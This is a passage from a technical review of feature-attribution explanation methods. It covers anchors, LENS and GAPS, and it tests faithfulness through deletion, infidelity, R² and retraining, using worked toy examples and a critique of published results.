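Anchors deal with the trade-off by asking the user for a minimum precision. In the first version, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Nothing Else Matters*, looked for the shortest rule that reaches it:

minimise the number of conditions, subject to precision ≥ 1 − ε

The earlier version of anchors used a rule's length as a stand-in for the effort of reading it. Longer rules generally cover fewer inputs, but length is an imperfect guide to coverage. A rule with one condition that holds for 5% of inputs covers fewer than a rule with two independent conditions that each hold for half, which covers 25%. The 2018 version prefers the rule with the highest coverage among those that reach the precision threshold.

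Checking every possible rule would take too long, so the search builds rules up:

1. Start with the empty rule.
2. Add each condition that is true of the input, one at a time, to form a set of candidate rules.
3. Estimate each candidate's precision by sampling inputs that satisfy it and querying the model. Keep sampling until the best candidate's lead is unlikely to be due to chance.
4. Keep the best candidate and repeat until a rule reaches the threshold. (The 2018 version keeps several candidates at each step.)

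For tabular data, Ribeiro and colleagues sampled whole rows from the data and then overwrote the features in the rule with the input's values. The marginal value function fills in removed features the same way, so the precision they estimated for a class label is the marginal v(S).

For the three-signal alarm, the anchor is the empty rule at a threshold of 0.6, either "A is on" or "B is on" at 0.7, and "A and B are on" at 0.9. The two candidates at 0.7 tie, so the choice between them depends on sampling noise. Two runs on the same input may therefore return different rules, which Ratul and colleagues list as a drawback of anchors.

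The Adult census example from the previous section shows how much a higher threshold can reduce generality. Dasgupta and colleagues produced its two anchors with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.95. The anchor with the higher threshold matched 77% fewer records, while sufficiency rose only from 0.95 to 0.98. The anchor with the lower threshold was wrong for 389 of the records it matched, and the other was wrong for 35.

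This trade was not worthwhile, since the first rule's sufficiency on the test data was 0.948, already very close to the stricter threshold. One of the three conditions in the second rule is a census sampling weight of at most 116,736, which excludes many people for a reason that means nothing to a reader. A precision threshold doesn't prevent this, because any condition that raises the estimated precision can enter the rule.

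Across the whole Adult dataset, Dasgupta and colleagues found that raising the threshold increased sufficiency but also gave more records a unique explanation, which makes consistency harder to estimate.

### Comparing anchors with LIME along the curve

To plot a curve for LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues assumed that each explanation applies to every input within a chosen distance of the one explained. Increasing the distance raises coverage and usually lowers precision. For anchors, they varied ε instead.

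Anchors and LIME were both tested on boosted-tree models with 400 trees. One model predicted income from the Adult data, and the other predicted whether a hospital patient would be readmitted within 30 days, later or never. With a single explanation, anchors had higher precision than LIME at every level of coverage on both datasets. LIME did particularly badly on the hospital data, which have more features, making distance a less useful measure of how similar two patients are.

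The researchers then simulated a user who sees several explanations. They set LIME's distance so that its precision averaged at least 95% for one explanation. As the user saw more explanations, anchors kept the higher precision and also covered more inputs. When the researchers chose anchors for their combined coverage, two anchors covered 65% of the Adult data and 81% of the hospital data.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions suit anchors, because both models behave simply over much of the input space. The result also depends on using distance to define where a LIME explanation applies. When their later simulation used the linear model's confidence instead, LIME often covered more inputs than anchors did. The 2016 curves are therefore better evidence that an explanation should state its scope than that rules are more general than weights.

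### LENS: search every set

Watson and colleagues proposed a search called LENS (local explanations via necessity and sufficiency). Instead of one rule, it returns every minimal set of features that reaches a precision threshold τ.

1. Estimate the precision of each set of features by sampling.
2. Go through the sets from the most to the least preferred. Smaller sets usually come first, but the user can supply another order, such as the cost of changing each feature.
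3. Skip any set that contains a set already accepted, and accept the others if their precision is at least τ. With sampled data, a statistical test can replace the direct comparison.
4. Report how much of the model's behaviour the accepted sets account for together.

The last step uses what Watson and colleagues call necessity, the share of inputs with the same prediction that match at least one accepted set. If we treat a rule as a classifier that guesses the model's prediction, sufficiency is its precision and necessity is its recall. Coverage is the share of all inputs that match, whatever their prediction.

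With τ = 0.9, LENS accepts only {A, B} for the three-signal alarm. This set matches two of the five inputs that set off the alarm, so its necessity is 0.4. The other three inputs set it off because C is on, which can't be part of the explanation here because C is off in the input being explained.

Lowering τ to 0.7 makes LENS accept {A} and {B} separately, with a combined necessity of 0.8. Their combined precision is only 0.667, below the threshold, because the alarm sounds for four of the six inputs that have A or B on. Each rule alone has a precision of 0.75, but the alarm sounds for every input that matches both rules, and the combined figure counts those inputs only once. A reader who treats a list of precise rules as one broad rule can therefore be wrong more often than the threshold suggests.

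Watson and colleagues compared LENS with SHAP on 50 records from the German Credit data and 25 spam emails. For each k from 1 to 9, they measured the sufficiency of SHAP's top k features and of the best set of size k that LENS found. The LENS sets had higher sufficiency at every size, which is nearly guaranteed because LENS searches all sets of that size for the most sufficient one. The comparison still shows that SHAP's ranking often misses the best set, as it does for the second alarm above. It doesn't measure how many other inputs the LENS sets cover.

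The comparison with anchors is more informative because both methods aim for a stated precision. With a target of 0.9, anchors fell short on 14 of 100 German Credit records, while LENS reached the target on all of them. The anchor software guarantees the target only with a certain probability, and its default setting allows a 10% failure rate, not far from the 14% observed. Watson and colleagues acknowledge that anchors might match LENS under a stricter setting.

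How a method removes features can matter as much as how it searches. In one test, a neural network classified the text "you better choose paul verhoeven even watched" as negative. The anchor contained six of the seven words, while LENS found that either "choose" or "even" was enough. The anchor software replaces words at random, but LENS in this test replaced them with a single placeholder for unknown words. The two methods therefore measured precision over different sets of texts, and a short rule that holds for one set may not hold for the other.

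LENS also needs a small number of features. The nine features in the German Credit data form 511 non-empty sets, but the 49 in the network-traffic data would form about 5.6 × 10¹⁴. Watson and colleagues suggest grouping features first, as they did when they divided each email into parts such as the sender, the subject and the first sentence. They argue that explanations with many separate parts would be hard to use anyway.

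### How GAPS changes the value function

Anchors and LENS replace the attribution with rules, whereas *GAPS* (Generality and Precision Shapley Attributions; Daley, Ratul and colleagues, 2022) keeps the attribution and changes the value function used to compute it. The team, which included all three researchers who carried out the 2021 evaluation of LIME and SHAP, aimed to improve on the poor scores reported there.

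GAPS gives each coalition S a reward with three terms:

r(S) = v(S) + λ_G · G(S) + λ_P · P(S)

Let c(z) be the probability that the model gives an input z of belonging to the class predicted for x.

- v(S) is the usual marginal value, with c as the output to explain.
- G(S) is the average of c(z) over artificial neighbours of x that the model puts in the same class as x.
- P(S) is the average of c(z) − 1 over artificial neighbours that the model puts in the opposite class. It is negative, so it acts as a penalty.

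The weights λ_G and λ_P are constants that the user sets to emphasise generality or precision.

The method creates a neighbour by leaving the features in S unchanged and replacing each of the others with a draw from a normal distribution, centred on the feature's value in x and with the feature's standard deviation across the dataset. The first term therefore uses samples from the whole dataset, while the other two use samples around x.

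The method then uses the KernelSHAP weights to fit a linear regression that predicts the rewards from which features are in each coalition. The coefficients are the attributions. KernelSHAP gives the empty and full coalitions infinite weight, so it handles them through constraints. Daley and colleagues don't explain how they treat these two coalitions.

The choice affects the size of the attributions but not their order. With λ_G = λ_P = 0, an ordinary regression with an intercept on the alarm's six partial coalitions gives 0.25, 0.25 and −0.25 instead of 0.292, 0.292 and −0.208, so every value is 0.042 lower. The rest of this analysis assumes the KernelSHAP constraints, so that the coefficients are the Shapley values of r.

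### Three attributions added together

The reward is a weighted sum of three value functions, so by linearity each feature's attribution is the same weighted sum of three Shapley values:

φᵢ(r) = φᵢ(v) + λ_G · φᵢ(G) + λ_P · φᵢ(P)

GAPS is therefore an ordinary marginal attribution plus two corrections. An analyst could compute the three lists once, then try any weights without querying the model again.

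The attributions add up to r(N) − r(∅), which is

[v(N) − v(∅)] + λ_G · [G(N) − G(∅)] + λ_P · [P(N) − P(∅)]

Only the first bracket is the gap between the prediction and the average prediction, and the others are usually not zero. When every feature is fixed, all the neighbours are copies of x, so G(N) is c(x). When no feature is fixed, G(∅) is the average confidence among same-class neighbours, which normally differs from c(x). P(N) is an average over no neighbours, because no copy of x can be in the opposite class. The formula leaves this case undefined, and the natural choice is to set P(N) to 0.

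We can work this out for the three-signal alarm with A = 1, B = 1, C = 0. Suppose the alarm treats any value above 0.5 as on. A signal that is on half the time has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the noise flips it about 16% of the time. The alarm outputs only 0 or 1, so c is 1 for every same-class neighbour and 0 for every opposite-class one.

| Coalition | v(S) | G(S) | P(S) |
|---|---|---|---|
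| none | 0.625 | 1 | −1 |
| A | 0.75 | 1 | −1 |
| B | 0.75 | 1 | −1 |
| C | 0.25 | 1 | −1 |
| A, B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A, C | 0.5 | 1 | −1 |
| B, C | 0.5 | 1 | −1 |
| A, B, C | 1 | 1 | 0 |

G never changes, so it contributes nothing, whatever λ_G is. P rises from −1 to 0 once both A and B are fixed, so its Shapley values are 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B and 0 for C. This makes the GAPS attributions 0.292 + 0.5λ_P for A and for B, and −0.208 for C. With λ_P = 1, the three attributions add up to 1.375, although the prediction is only 0.375 above the average.

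Because GAPS attributions don't add up to the correct total, a reader can't interpret an attribution as a share of the prediction. GAPS also loses SHAP's guarantee of perfect consistency, which requires the total to be the prediction minus a constant that is the same for every input. In GAPS, G(∅) and P(∅) depend on neighbours centred on x, so they vary between inputs.

### What the extra terms reward

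The penalty can improve a ranking. For the second alarm, with the power supply D, P(S) rises from −1 to 0 when the coalition contains D and at least one of A and B. The Shapley values of P are 2/3 for D and 1/6 for each of A and B, so D moves ahead of them once λ_P exceeds 0.05. The top two features are then D and either A or B, which raises the precision from 0.9 to 1 and the coverage from 0.25 to 0.45. A small correction to the value function can thus achieve part of what LENS does without searching over all sets.

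But P(S) averages only over the neighbours in the opposite class, so unlike the precision of a rule, it does not depend on how many of them there are. In the three-signal alarm, fixing A cuts the share of neighbours that leave the alarm silent from about 25% to 13%, yet P stays at −1. A coalition with one neighbour in a hundred in the opposite class gets the same penalty as a coalition with 99, if the model is equally confident about them.

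This matters more with many features, because a coalition that leaves dozens of features free nearly always has some opposite-class neighbours. For most coalitions, the penalty therefore reflects only the model's confidence about those neighbours. Whether a rare opposite-class neighbour appears also depends on how many neighbours the software samples. Dividing both sums by the total number of neighbours would fix this. For a model that outputs labels, G would then be the share of neighbours with the same prediction as x, which is the precision of the rule in the region around x.

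The generality term differs even more from Daley and colleagues' measure, which is the overlap between the top features of neighbouring inputs. Nothing in the reward compares one input's attribution with another's. G(S) is higher when the same-class neighbours get more confident predictions, but this doesn't necessarily make their explanations more alike. G(S) also doesn't measure coverage, because it doesn't count how many real inputs share the fixed values.

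Normal noise also suits yes/no columns poorly, and the network data contain them because the researchers converted three categorical features into such columns. A column that marks a category found in 1% of records has a standard deviation of about 0.1. Moving its value past the midpoint between 0 and 1 takes a draw five standard deviations from the centre, which happens less than once in a million draws. If a forest splits this column at the midpoint, almost all the neighbours would fall on the same side, so the two extra terms would give the column almost no credit.

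### What the GAPS experiments found

Daley and colleagues repeated the 2021 attack-detection experiment using random forests trained on network traffic (UNSW-NB15) and on power-system records. They state that the LIME and SHAP results come from the earlier study. The table shows the mean neighbour overlap from both papers.

| Data | Neighbours (h) | Top features (k) | SHAP, 2021 paper | SHAP, 2022 paper | GAPS | LIME, 2022 paper |
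|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 1 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.37 |
| Network | 1 | 5 | 4.21 | 4.11 | 3.91 | 1.83 |
| Network | 1 | 10 | 8.50 | 8.64 | 8.27 | 5.46 |
| Network | 10 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.01 |
| Network | 10 | 5 | 4.03 | 3.83 | 3.61 | 1.81 |
| Network | 10 | 10 | 8.19 | 8.42 | 7.82 | 5.44 |
| Power | 1 | 1 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Power | 1 | 5 | 2.18 | 2.09 | 0.76 | 0.22 |
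| Power | 1 | 10 | 4.78 | 4.41 | 1.82 | 0.83 |
| Power | 10 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Power | 10 | 5 | 1.20 | 1.57 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Power | 10 | 10 | 3.17 | 3.36 | 1.86 | 0.87 |

In the GAPS paper's tables for the network data, SHAP has a higher mean overlap than GAPS for every combination of neighbours and features, including the five-neighbour cases that the table above leaves out. With one neighbour and ten features, for example, SHAP scores 8.64 and GAPS scores 8.27. These results contradict the paper's conclusion, which states that GAPS had higher overlap than both LIME and SHAP on the network data. Using the 2021 SHAP figures doesn't change the outcome on this dataset.

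On the power-system data, the paper acknowledges that GAPS did worse than SHAP on both measures, though it did better than LIME on both. With one neighbour, GAPS's overlap was less than half of SHAP's, regardless of the number of features.

The only result that favours GAPS over SHAP is therefore reverse precision on the network data. Daley and colleagues report that GAPS scored lower, and so better, for every number of features, but they show this only in a bar chart. In figures Cuzzocrea and colleagues published a year later, SHAP's reverse precision on these data is 0% with seven or more features. If the two papers used the same SHAP results, GAPS could at best have tied with SHAP for those numbers of features.

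A gain in reverse precision with a small loss of overlap would be a trade-off of the kind the two weights are supposed to control, not the improvement on both measures claimed in the abstract. The gain could also have come from favouring features with more distinctive values.

The paper doesn't report λ_G or λ_P, so readers can't tell which trade-off the researchers chose or whether they used the same weights on both datasets. It also doesn't report how many coalitions or neighbours they sampled, which makes it hard to tell whether GAPS does worse than SHAP because of its reward function or because of estimation error. SHAP has an exact algorithm for forests, whereas GAPS has to estimate its attributions from sampled coalitions and neighbours. Sampling noise would lower the overlap between neighbouring inputs even if the method were sound.

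The baseline scores are also doubtful, because they differ between the two papers even though the 2022 GAPS paper supposedly reuses the 2021 results. LIME's overlap on the network data, with one neighbour and ten features, is 4.47 in the 2021 paper and 5.46 in the GAPS paper. SHAP's top-1 overlap on the power data, with ten neighbours, rises from 0.12 to 0.32, which is more than the difference between SHAP and GAPS in the GAPS paper. The researchers may have retrained the forests or explained a different set of attacks, but the GAPS paper doesn't mention either.

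### Later work on GAPS

The same group published two more papers on the subject in 2023 without testing GAPS again. The first, by Cuzzocrea and colleagues (2023), evaluates only LIME and SHAP, doesn't cite GAPS, and describes precision as still an open problem for attribution methods. *An AI Framework for Modelling and Evaluating Attribution Methods* (Cuzzocrea, Alahy Ratul and colleagues, 2023) also focuses on LIME and SHAP.

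Ratul (2024), one of the developers of GAPS, lists it as one of four contributions in the doctoral dissertation *Interpretation and Robustness of Black-Box ML Models for Secure Cyber Space* and describes it as a new approach that improves explanations. No independent group appears to have replicated the results.

### An experiment that would test the method

The most important missing comparison is between GAPS and the same method with both weights set to zero. With zero weights, the same code computes a plain marginal attribution, so any difference in the results must come from the extra terms.

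1. Train one forest per dataset, and explain the same attacks with every method.
2. Compute the three attributions, φ(v), φ(G) and φ(P), from the same sampled coalitions, with enough queries that repeated runs agree on the top features.
3. Combine them with a grid of values for λ_G and λ_P that includes zero.
4. For each pair of weights, turn the top-k features into a rule and measure its precision and coverage on real records. Continuous features need ranges instead of exact values, since exact matches are rare.
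5. Measure neighbour overlap as well, and compare it with the overlap between random pairs of attacks.
6. Choose the weights on one set of attacks and report the results on another.

Each pair of weights then gives one point on a graph of precision against coverage. The abstract's claim would hold if some pair beat the zero-weight version on both precision and generality for new attacks. If higher precision always came with lower generality, GAPS would still be useful for choosing between them, as long as it did better than changing k, which also trades one for the other and takes no extra computation. If the zero-weight version's overlap were well below TreeSHAP's, estimation error would explain at least part of the poor results on the power-system data.

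Anchors belong on the same graph because they are optimized directly for high coverage at a given precision. On a dataset with about ten features, an exhaustive search like the one in LENS could also find the best achievable curve. The distance between this curve and SHAP's top-k rules would show how much GAPS could improve on those rules.

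## Testing whether an attribution is faithful to the model

Faithfulness concerns what the model computes for the input being explained, unlike precision and generality, which concern other inputs. The right attribution is unknown for most models, so most tests alter the input and check whether the output changes as the attribution implies.

### Deletion and insertion

The best-known test, deletion, removes features one at a time, starting with the largest attribution, and averages the outputs:

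deletion score = (1/L) · Σ f(x without its top k features), for k = 1 to L

A low score is good because removing the features behind a prediction should lower the output quickly. If we fill in removed signals at random for the alarm with A = 1, B = 1, C = 0, the outputs are the coalition values from the first calculation.

| Order of removal | After one | After two | After three | Deletion score |
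|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.458 |
| A, C, B | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| C, A, B | 1 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.792 |

The Shapley values of 0.292, 0.292 and −0.208 for A, B and C put C last, which gives the best possible score whichever of A and B comes first. But the test uses only the order, so attributions of 100, 2 and 1 would get the same score.

Software that ranks features by absolute attribution can give a misleading result. Against the reference input A = 0, B = 0, C = 1, the attributions are 0.333, 0.333 and −0.667. Ranking by absolute value removes C first, which keeps the alarm sounding throughout and gives the worst possible score of 1. Ranking by signed value gives a score of 0.333.

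Insertion starts with every feature removed and restores them from the top, so a high score is good. For a short list of features R, Jay DeYoung and colleagues proposed two similar scores in 2020:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without R)

retention loss = f(x) − f(x with only R)

They call retention loss "sufficiency", but it differs from the probability of that name in the section on precision. A faithful list should have high comprehensiveness and low retention loss. The list "A and B" has a comprehensiveness of 0.75 and a retention loss of 0.

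Either score can mislead on its own. Suppose all three signals are on and we turn removed signals off. C alone is enough to sound the alarm, but removing it changes nothing because A and B are still on. Its comprehensiveness is therefore 0, and only its retention loss, also 0, shows that C is enough. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026), a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, lists such redundancy among the known faults of tests that alter the input.

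### Tests that use the numbers

Faithfulness correlation tests the relative sizes of the attributions as well as their order. It draws many sets S of the same size, replaces their features with baseline values, and computes

Corr( f(x) − f(x without S), Σ φᵢ )

where the sum runs over the features in S. A score of 1 means that the two quantities rise and fall together perfectly. Correlation ignores scale and any constant added to every attribution. If we turn the alarm's signals off one at a time, the output falls by 1, 1 and 0. Attributions of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 score 1, but so do 100, 100 and 99. If we turn off two signals at a time, the output always falls by 1 and the correlation is undefined.

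Infidelity, which Chih-Kuan Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2019, also penalises attributions of the wrong size. It subtracts a random change I from the input and measures the squared error in the predicted fall:

infidelity = E[(Σ Iᵢφᵢ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

The formula treats φᵢ as an effect per unit of change, so we divide a Shapley value by the feature's distance from its reference value before testing it this way. That distance is 1 for a signal that goes from on to off.

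Sarpong and Commey point out that the attribution with the lowest infidelity is a least-squares solution that depends on which input changes the tester samples.

| Signals turned off | Best attributions for A and B |
|---|---|
| A alone or B alone, equally often | 1 and 1 |
| A alone, B alone or both, equally often | 0.667 and 0.667 |
| always both | any two numbers that add up to 1 |

In the first row, the best-scoring attributions add up to 2, although the output falls only from 1 to 0. The Shapley values of 0.5 and 0.5 score best only in the last row. C's attribution never affects the score, because C is already off.

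*Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) uses a version that first multiplies each attribution by the constant that fits best. This makes methods with different scales comparable, but it also gives 0.5 and 0.5 a perfect score in the first row.

### The weighted R-squared

KernelSHAP's regression provides another test, because it measures how well sums of attributions predict the coalition values. *HyperSHAP* (2025), which uses Shapley values to explain the tuning of machine learning models, expresses the quality of this fit as a Shapley-weighted R². Over the partial coalitions, we can write it as

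R² = 1 − Σ k(S) · (v(S) − v(∅) − Σ φᵢ)² / Σ k(S) · (v(S) − v̄)²

where k(S) is KernelSHAP's weight and v̄ is the weighted average of the coalition values. A score of 1 means that the attributions reproduce every value.

The alarm's exact Shapley values have an R² of only 0.38 because one number per signal cannot describe how A and B work together. Adding terms for all the interactions would raise it to 1. A low R² is therefore a useful warning that an attribution, even an exact one, leaves out a lot.

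Shapley values are the best fit only among attributions with the correct total. Attributions of 0.175, 0.175 and −0.325 score 0.97 for the alarm, although they add up to 0.025 instead of 0.375. The best fit also depends on the weights, as Covert and Lee note. With equal weights on all eight coalitions and a free constant, the best fit matches that of the one-split trees described earlier, and its coefficients are the Banzhaf values, which come from another rule in game theory.

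*Faith-Shap* (2022) uses "faithful" in this sense, to describe attributions whose sums approximate the value function. But defining the value function requires choosing how to remove features, so an attribution can be faithful to it without answering a reader's question about the model.

### A test has to remove features too

The earlier example in which B copies A and the model is "A or C" shows the problem. The marginal and conditional attributions have the same total, so we can compare their weighted R² fairly.

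| How the test removes signals | Marginal attribution (0.375, 0, −0.125) | Conditional attribution (0.167, 0.167, −0.083) |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal rule | 0.79 | 0.31 |
| Conditional rule | −0.20 | 0.50 |

The attribution that removes signals the same way as the test scores highest. This was predictable without running the test, because Shapley values are the best additive fit to their own value function. The negative score means that the marginal attribution predicts the conditional values worse than their average does.

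Other tests have the same bias, though it is less obvious. Picard, Boissin and colleagues proved in *Back to the Baseline* (2025) that even for a linear model, the best attribution under deletion depends on how the test alters features. Suppose a model outputs 3x₁ + x₂, and the input is x₁ = 1, x₂ = 5. Setting x₁ to zero changes the output by 3, and setting x₂ to zero changes it by 5, so x₂ matters more under this test. Adding the same amount of noise to either feature changes the output three times as much for x₁ as for x₂, so x₁ matters more. Methods that multiply a feature's weight by its value therefore score better on the first test, and methods that report the weight alone score better on the second.

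They then tested more than 15 attribution methods on an image classifier, using 11 ways of altering pixels, including noise, constant colours and local averages. The ranking of the methods under deletion changed considerably with the type of alteration, so a researcher could choose the alteration that favours a preferred method.

Insertion gave more stable rankings than deletion, but for a bad reason. It starts from a blank image, and about 80% of its score came from images far from anything the model had seen in training. An attribution therefore scores well on insertion mostly by making such an image look normal again quickly. Most of deletion's score came from fairly realistic images.

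More realistic filling causes a different problem. Picard and colleagues describe a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A deletion test correctly removes the snow first, but a program that fills the gap realistically paints in more snow, so the output barely falls. None of the 11 fill-in rules both removed the information and kept the images realistic. The researchers' alternative, an image designed to produce no activity in the model's second-to-last layer, improved this trade-off but did not eliminate it.

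### Removing features and retraining

Sara Hooker and colleagues argued that an output may fall after deletion because the altered input is strange, not because it has lost information. Their remedy, remove and retrain (ROAR), lets a new model get used to the gaps:

1. Compute attributions for every record.
2. Blank out the top features in each record, for example the top 10%.
3. Train a new model on the altered records and measure its accuracy.
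4. Compare this with the accuracy after blanking out the same number of features at random.

Removing the features that a good attribution method ranks highest should reduce accuracy more than removing features at random. Another test keeps only the top-ranked features and measures how much accuracy remains.

Gevaert and colleagues object that retraining measures how informative the features are in the data, not whether the original model used them. Suppose again that B copies A and the outcome is "A or C". The original model uses A, not B. If we remove A from every record and retrain, the new model can use B and stay perfectly accurate, so A looks unimportant. Which features are missing can also carry information about the outcome, for example if the attribution method removes different features for each class.

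The test scores a method over a whole dataset, so it can't show whether a single attribution is faithful. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, describes a faster alternative called ROAD that avoids retraining. But the survey adds that popular tests, including ROAD, give quite inconsistent results across models, datasets and stages of training.

### Models with known answers

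Another approach is to build a model whose workings are known, so that the right attribution is known too. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) sets the weights of small neural networks by hand so that each performs one operation, such as a logical AND, an OR, or a weighted sum in which one feature changes another's weight. It scores most attributions by squared distance from the expected answer.

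*AttributionLab* (2023) also designs its networks and checks whether an attribution finds the relevant features and gives them the right signs. *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (2021) controls the data instead. This helps when a test needs conditional averages, but a model trained on those data may not have learned the intended pattern.

When inputs interact, knowing exactly how a hand-built model works doesn't determine how to divide their joint effect. Lee and colleagues derive their expected answers by setting inputs to a baseline value, usually zero, which is another removal rule. In the alarm example, turning A and B off one at a time gives each an attribution of 1, while Shapley's rule gives each 0.5.

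Testing with irrelevant features is safer. In one of the hand-built networks, some inputs add the same amount to every class's score, so they can't affect the predicted probabilities and should get no credit. This test exposed a fault in Captum, a widely used software library, whose version of DeepLIFT applied a normalisation step at the wrong layer and credited the irrelevant inputs. Correcting this reduced the average error from 62.9 to 0. The features in such a test should be independent, because conditional attributions credit, by design, unused features that are correlated with used ones.

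Lee and colleagues acknowledge that success on hand-built networks doesn't guarantee success on real ones, so these tests are better for finding a method's mistakes than for showing that it works.

### Weak agreement among tests

Gevaert and colleagues compared these tests for 14 attribution methods on eight image datasets, with 256 images from each, and found low correlations between most tests. The scores would mostly rise and fall together if all the tests measured one property. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) similarly reports that researchers have found such tests inconsistent and suspect they measure different things.

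Versions of the same test with different fill-in values agreed better. On ImageNet, the correlations were 0.75 to 0.87 for deletion and 0.54 to 0.89 for insertion. These results are compatible with the unstable deletion rankings that Picard and colleagues found. Gevaert and colleagues took one method at a time and checked whether the same images scored well under both versions. That can be true even if changing the fill-in value raises some methods' scores more than others' and so changes their ranking.

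### The 2026 work on disagreeing criteria

In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) asked how to choose among tests that disagree. They built a model with four yes/no features and an output of 20, then scored three attributions of the same prediction. Comprehensiveness and retention loss use each attribution's top two features.

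| Attribution | Infidelity (lower is better) | Retention loss (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution scores better on one test. The results have no sampling error, so a larger experiment would not resolve the disagreement. Shanklin and colleagues trace it to ambiguity in the explanation. A list of two features could mean that the prediction depends on them, or that they are enough to support it.

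They show that eight common criteria differ in three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which model responses count in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They recommend justifying these choices from the setting when criteria disagree, instead of looking for one correct measure. The justification can draw on the form of the explanation, the rules about what it must disclose, and the purpose of the disclosure. They also recommend publishing the choices and the reasons for them.

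### When the test is the Shapley ranking

Their main example is the notice that American lenders send to rejected applicants. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed grouping related features into factors, computing each factor's baseline Shapley contribution against an approved applicant, and naming the factors with the largest contributions. Shanklin and colleagues proved that one faithfulness score ranks notices of equal length exactly as this procedure does:

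score(N) = Corr( s(x) − s(x without D), |N ∩ D| / r )

Here s is the log-odds of default, N is the set of r factors named in the notice, and D is a random group of factors drawn with KernelSHAP's weights. Removing a factor means giving it the approved applicant's values. The score is high if removing D lowers the log-odds most when D includes many of the named factors.

The proof rearranges the Shapley formula. Let Δ(D) be the fall in the log-odds when we remove the group D, let t be the number of factors in D, and let m be the number of factors in total. In the contribution of factor g, Δ(D) has the weight w(t − 1) if g belongs to D and −w(t) if it doesn't, where w(t) = t!(m − t − 1)!/m!. The gap between these weights, w(t − 1) + w(t), is proportional to KernelSHAP's weight for D, and everything else is the same for all factors. So

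φ(g) = c · E[Δ(D) · 1(g is in D)] + C

where 1(g is in D) equals 1 if D contains g and 0 otherwise, and c > 0 and C are the same for every factor. Averaging over the r named factors replaces that indicator with |N ∩ D|/r. This fraction has the same mean and spread for every notice of length r, so turning the average into a correlation doesn't change the ranking.

We can check this on the alarm with "all off" as the reference input and two named signals.

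| Signals named | Mean Shapley contribution | Correlation score |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.77 |
| A and C | 0.25 | 0 |
| B and C | 0.25 | 0 |

A lender that chose its reasons by baseline Shapley contributions and then reported this score would get the highest possible result for any model and applicant. The score would show that the lender had done the calculation correctly, but not that the calculation suits the purpose.

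Shanklin and colleagues separately consider the purpose of a notice, which should explain why an applicant fell short of approval. This supports using a reference applicant close to the approval threshold. The Wells Fargo procedure allows this, but its published example uses a profile well above the threshold.

They are less clear on how to divide joint effects. Suppose a short credit history and high credit use together add 4 to the log-odds, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley's rule splits the 4 equally, giving each factor 2, so a notice that lists the top two reasons names missed payments and inquiries. Yet fixing either the short history or the high credit use would lower the log-odds by 4, more than fixing either named factor. If the record of credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check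 it.

Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone doesn't work in every case. Two problems that are each enough to trigger a penalty would get no credit, as in the earlier "1 OR 1" example. Shanklin and colleagues therefore leave the choice open.

### Using a matched test openly

Testing an attribution with its own removal rule is reasonable if that rule fits the question. For example, a developer who wants to know which input values change the output can use the marginal rule in both the attribution and the test.

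The tester has to disclose the match, or readers may mistake a predictable win for independent evidence. A matched test can still catch problems, since sampled attributions and approximations such as DeepSHAP may be far from the exact values. The test is less informative about a method designed to maximise its score. Dembinsky and colleagues warn that a measure may stop being a reliable check once a method optimises for it.

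### Choosing two or three tests

Dembinsky and colleagues recommend using several complementary tests and a comparison with random explanations. Gevaert and colleagues suggest choosing the tests with a pilot study. The following procedure combines their advice and also varies the removal rule.

1. Write down what the attribution is supposed to claim, including the output and the reference. "These inputs raised this applicant's log-odds compared with accepted applicants" is specific enough to test.
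2. Choose one test that matches the claim. For this example, delete the top features and fill them in from the records of accepted applicants.
3. Choose a second test with a different removal rule that also checks the opposite direction. For example, keep only the top features and fill in the rest from records similar to the applicant's. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) distinguishes tests that catch unimportant features marked as important from tests that catch important features the explanation missed, and it helps to have one of each.
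4. If possible, add a test that doesn't remove anything from the input. One option is a hand-built model with independent features, some of them irrelevant. Another is to replace a neural network's weights with random ones and recompute the attribution. If it hardly changes, it can't reflect what the network learned.
5. Try the tests that produce scores on a small sample, together with random attributions. Gevaert and colleagues used 64 images. Drop a test if it ranks the methods almost at random from one input to the next, and keep only one of any two tests that nearly always agree.
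6. Fix the choices, run the tests on new inputs, and report every score with its removal rule, including scores that disagree.

Averaging the scores would hide the differences between them, which are the most useful information. If an attribution scores well on the matched test but poorly on the test with realistic filling, it may describe how the model handles artificial mixtures of records better than how it handles real applicants.

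## How the methods compare on faithfulness

Published comparisons vary the estimator, the value function or the whole attribution method, and a higher score means something different in each case. When only the estimator varies, the scores show whether reducing estimation error improves faithfulness. Changing the value function also changes what the attributions measure. Comparisons of SHAP with other methods usually change both the estimator and the value function, and often the size of the features as well.

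### More queries for the same attribution

Lower estimation error raises the score on some faithfulness tests but not on others. For attributions with the correct total, the weighted R² falls in proportion to the squared estimation error, because exact Shapley values fit best among attributions with that total. For the three-signal alarm, averaging only the two orderings that begin with A gives A, B and C attributions of 0.125, 0.375 and −0.125 instead of 0.292, 0.292 and −0.208. This lowers the R² from 0.38 to 0.14, but the deletion score stays at 0.458, the best possible, because C still comes last.

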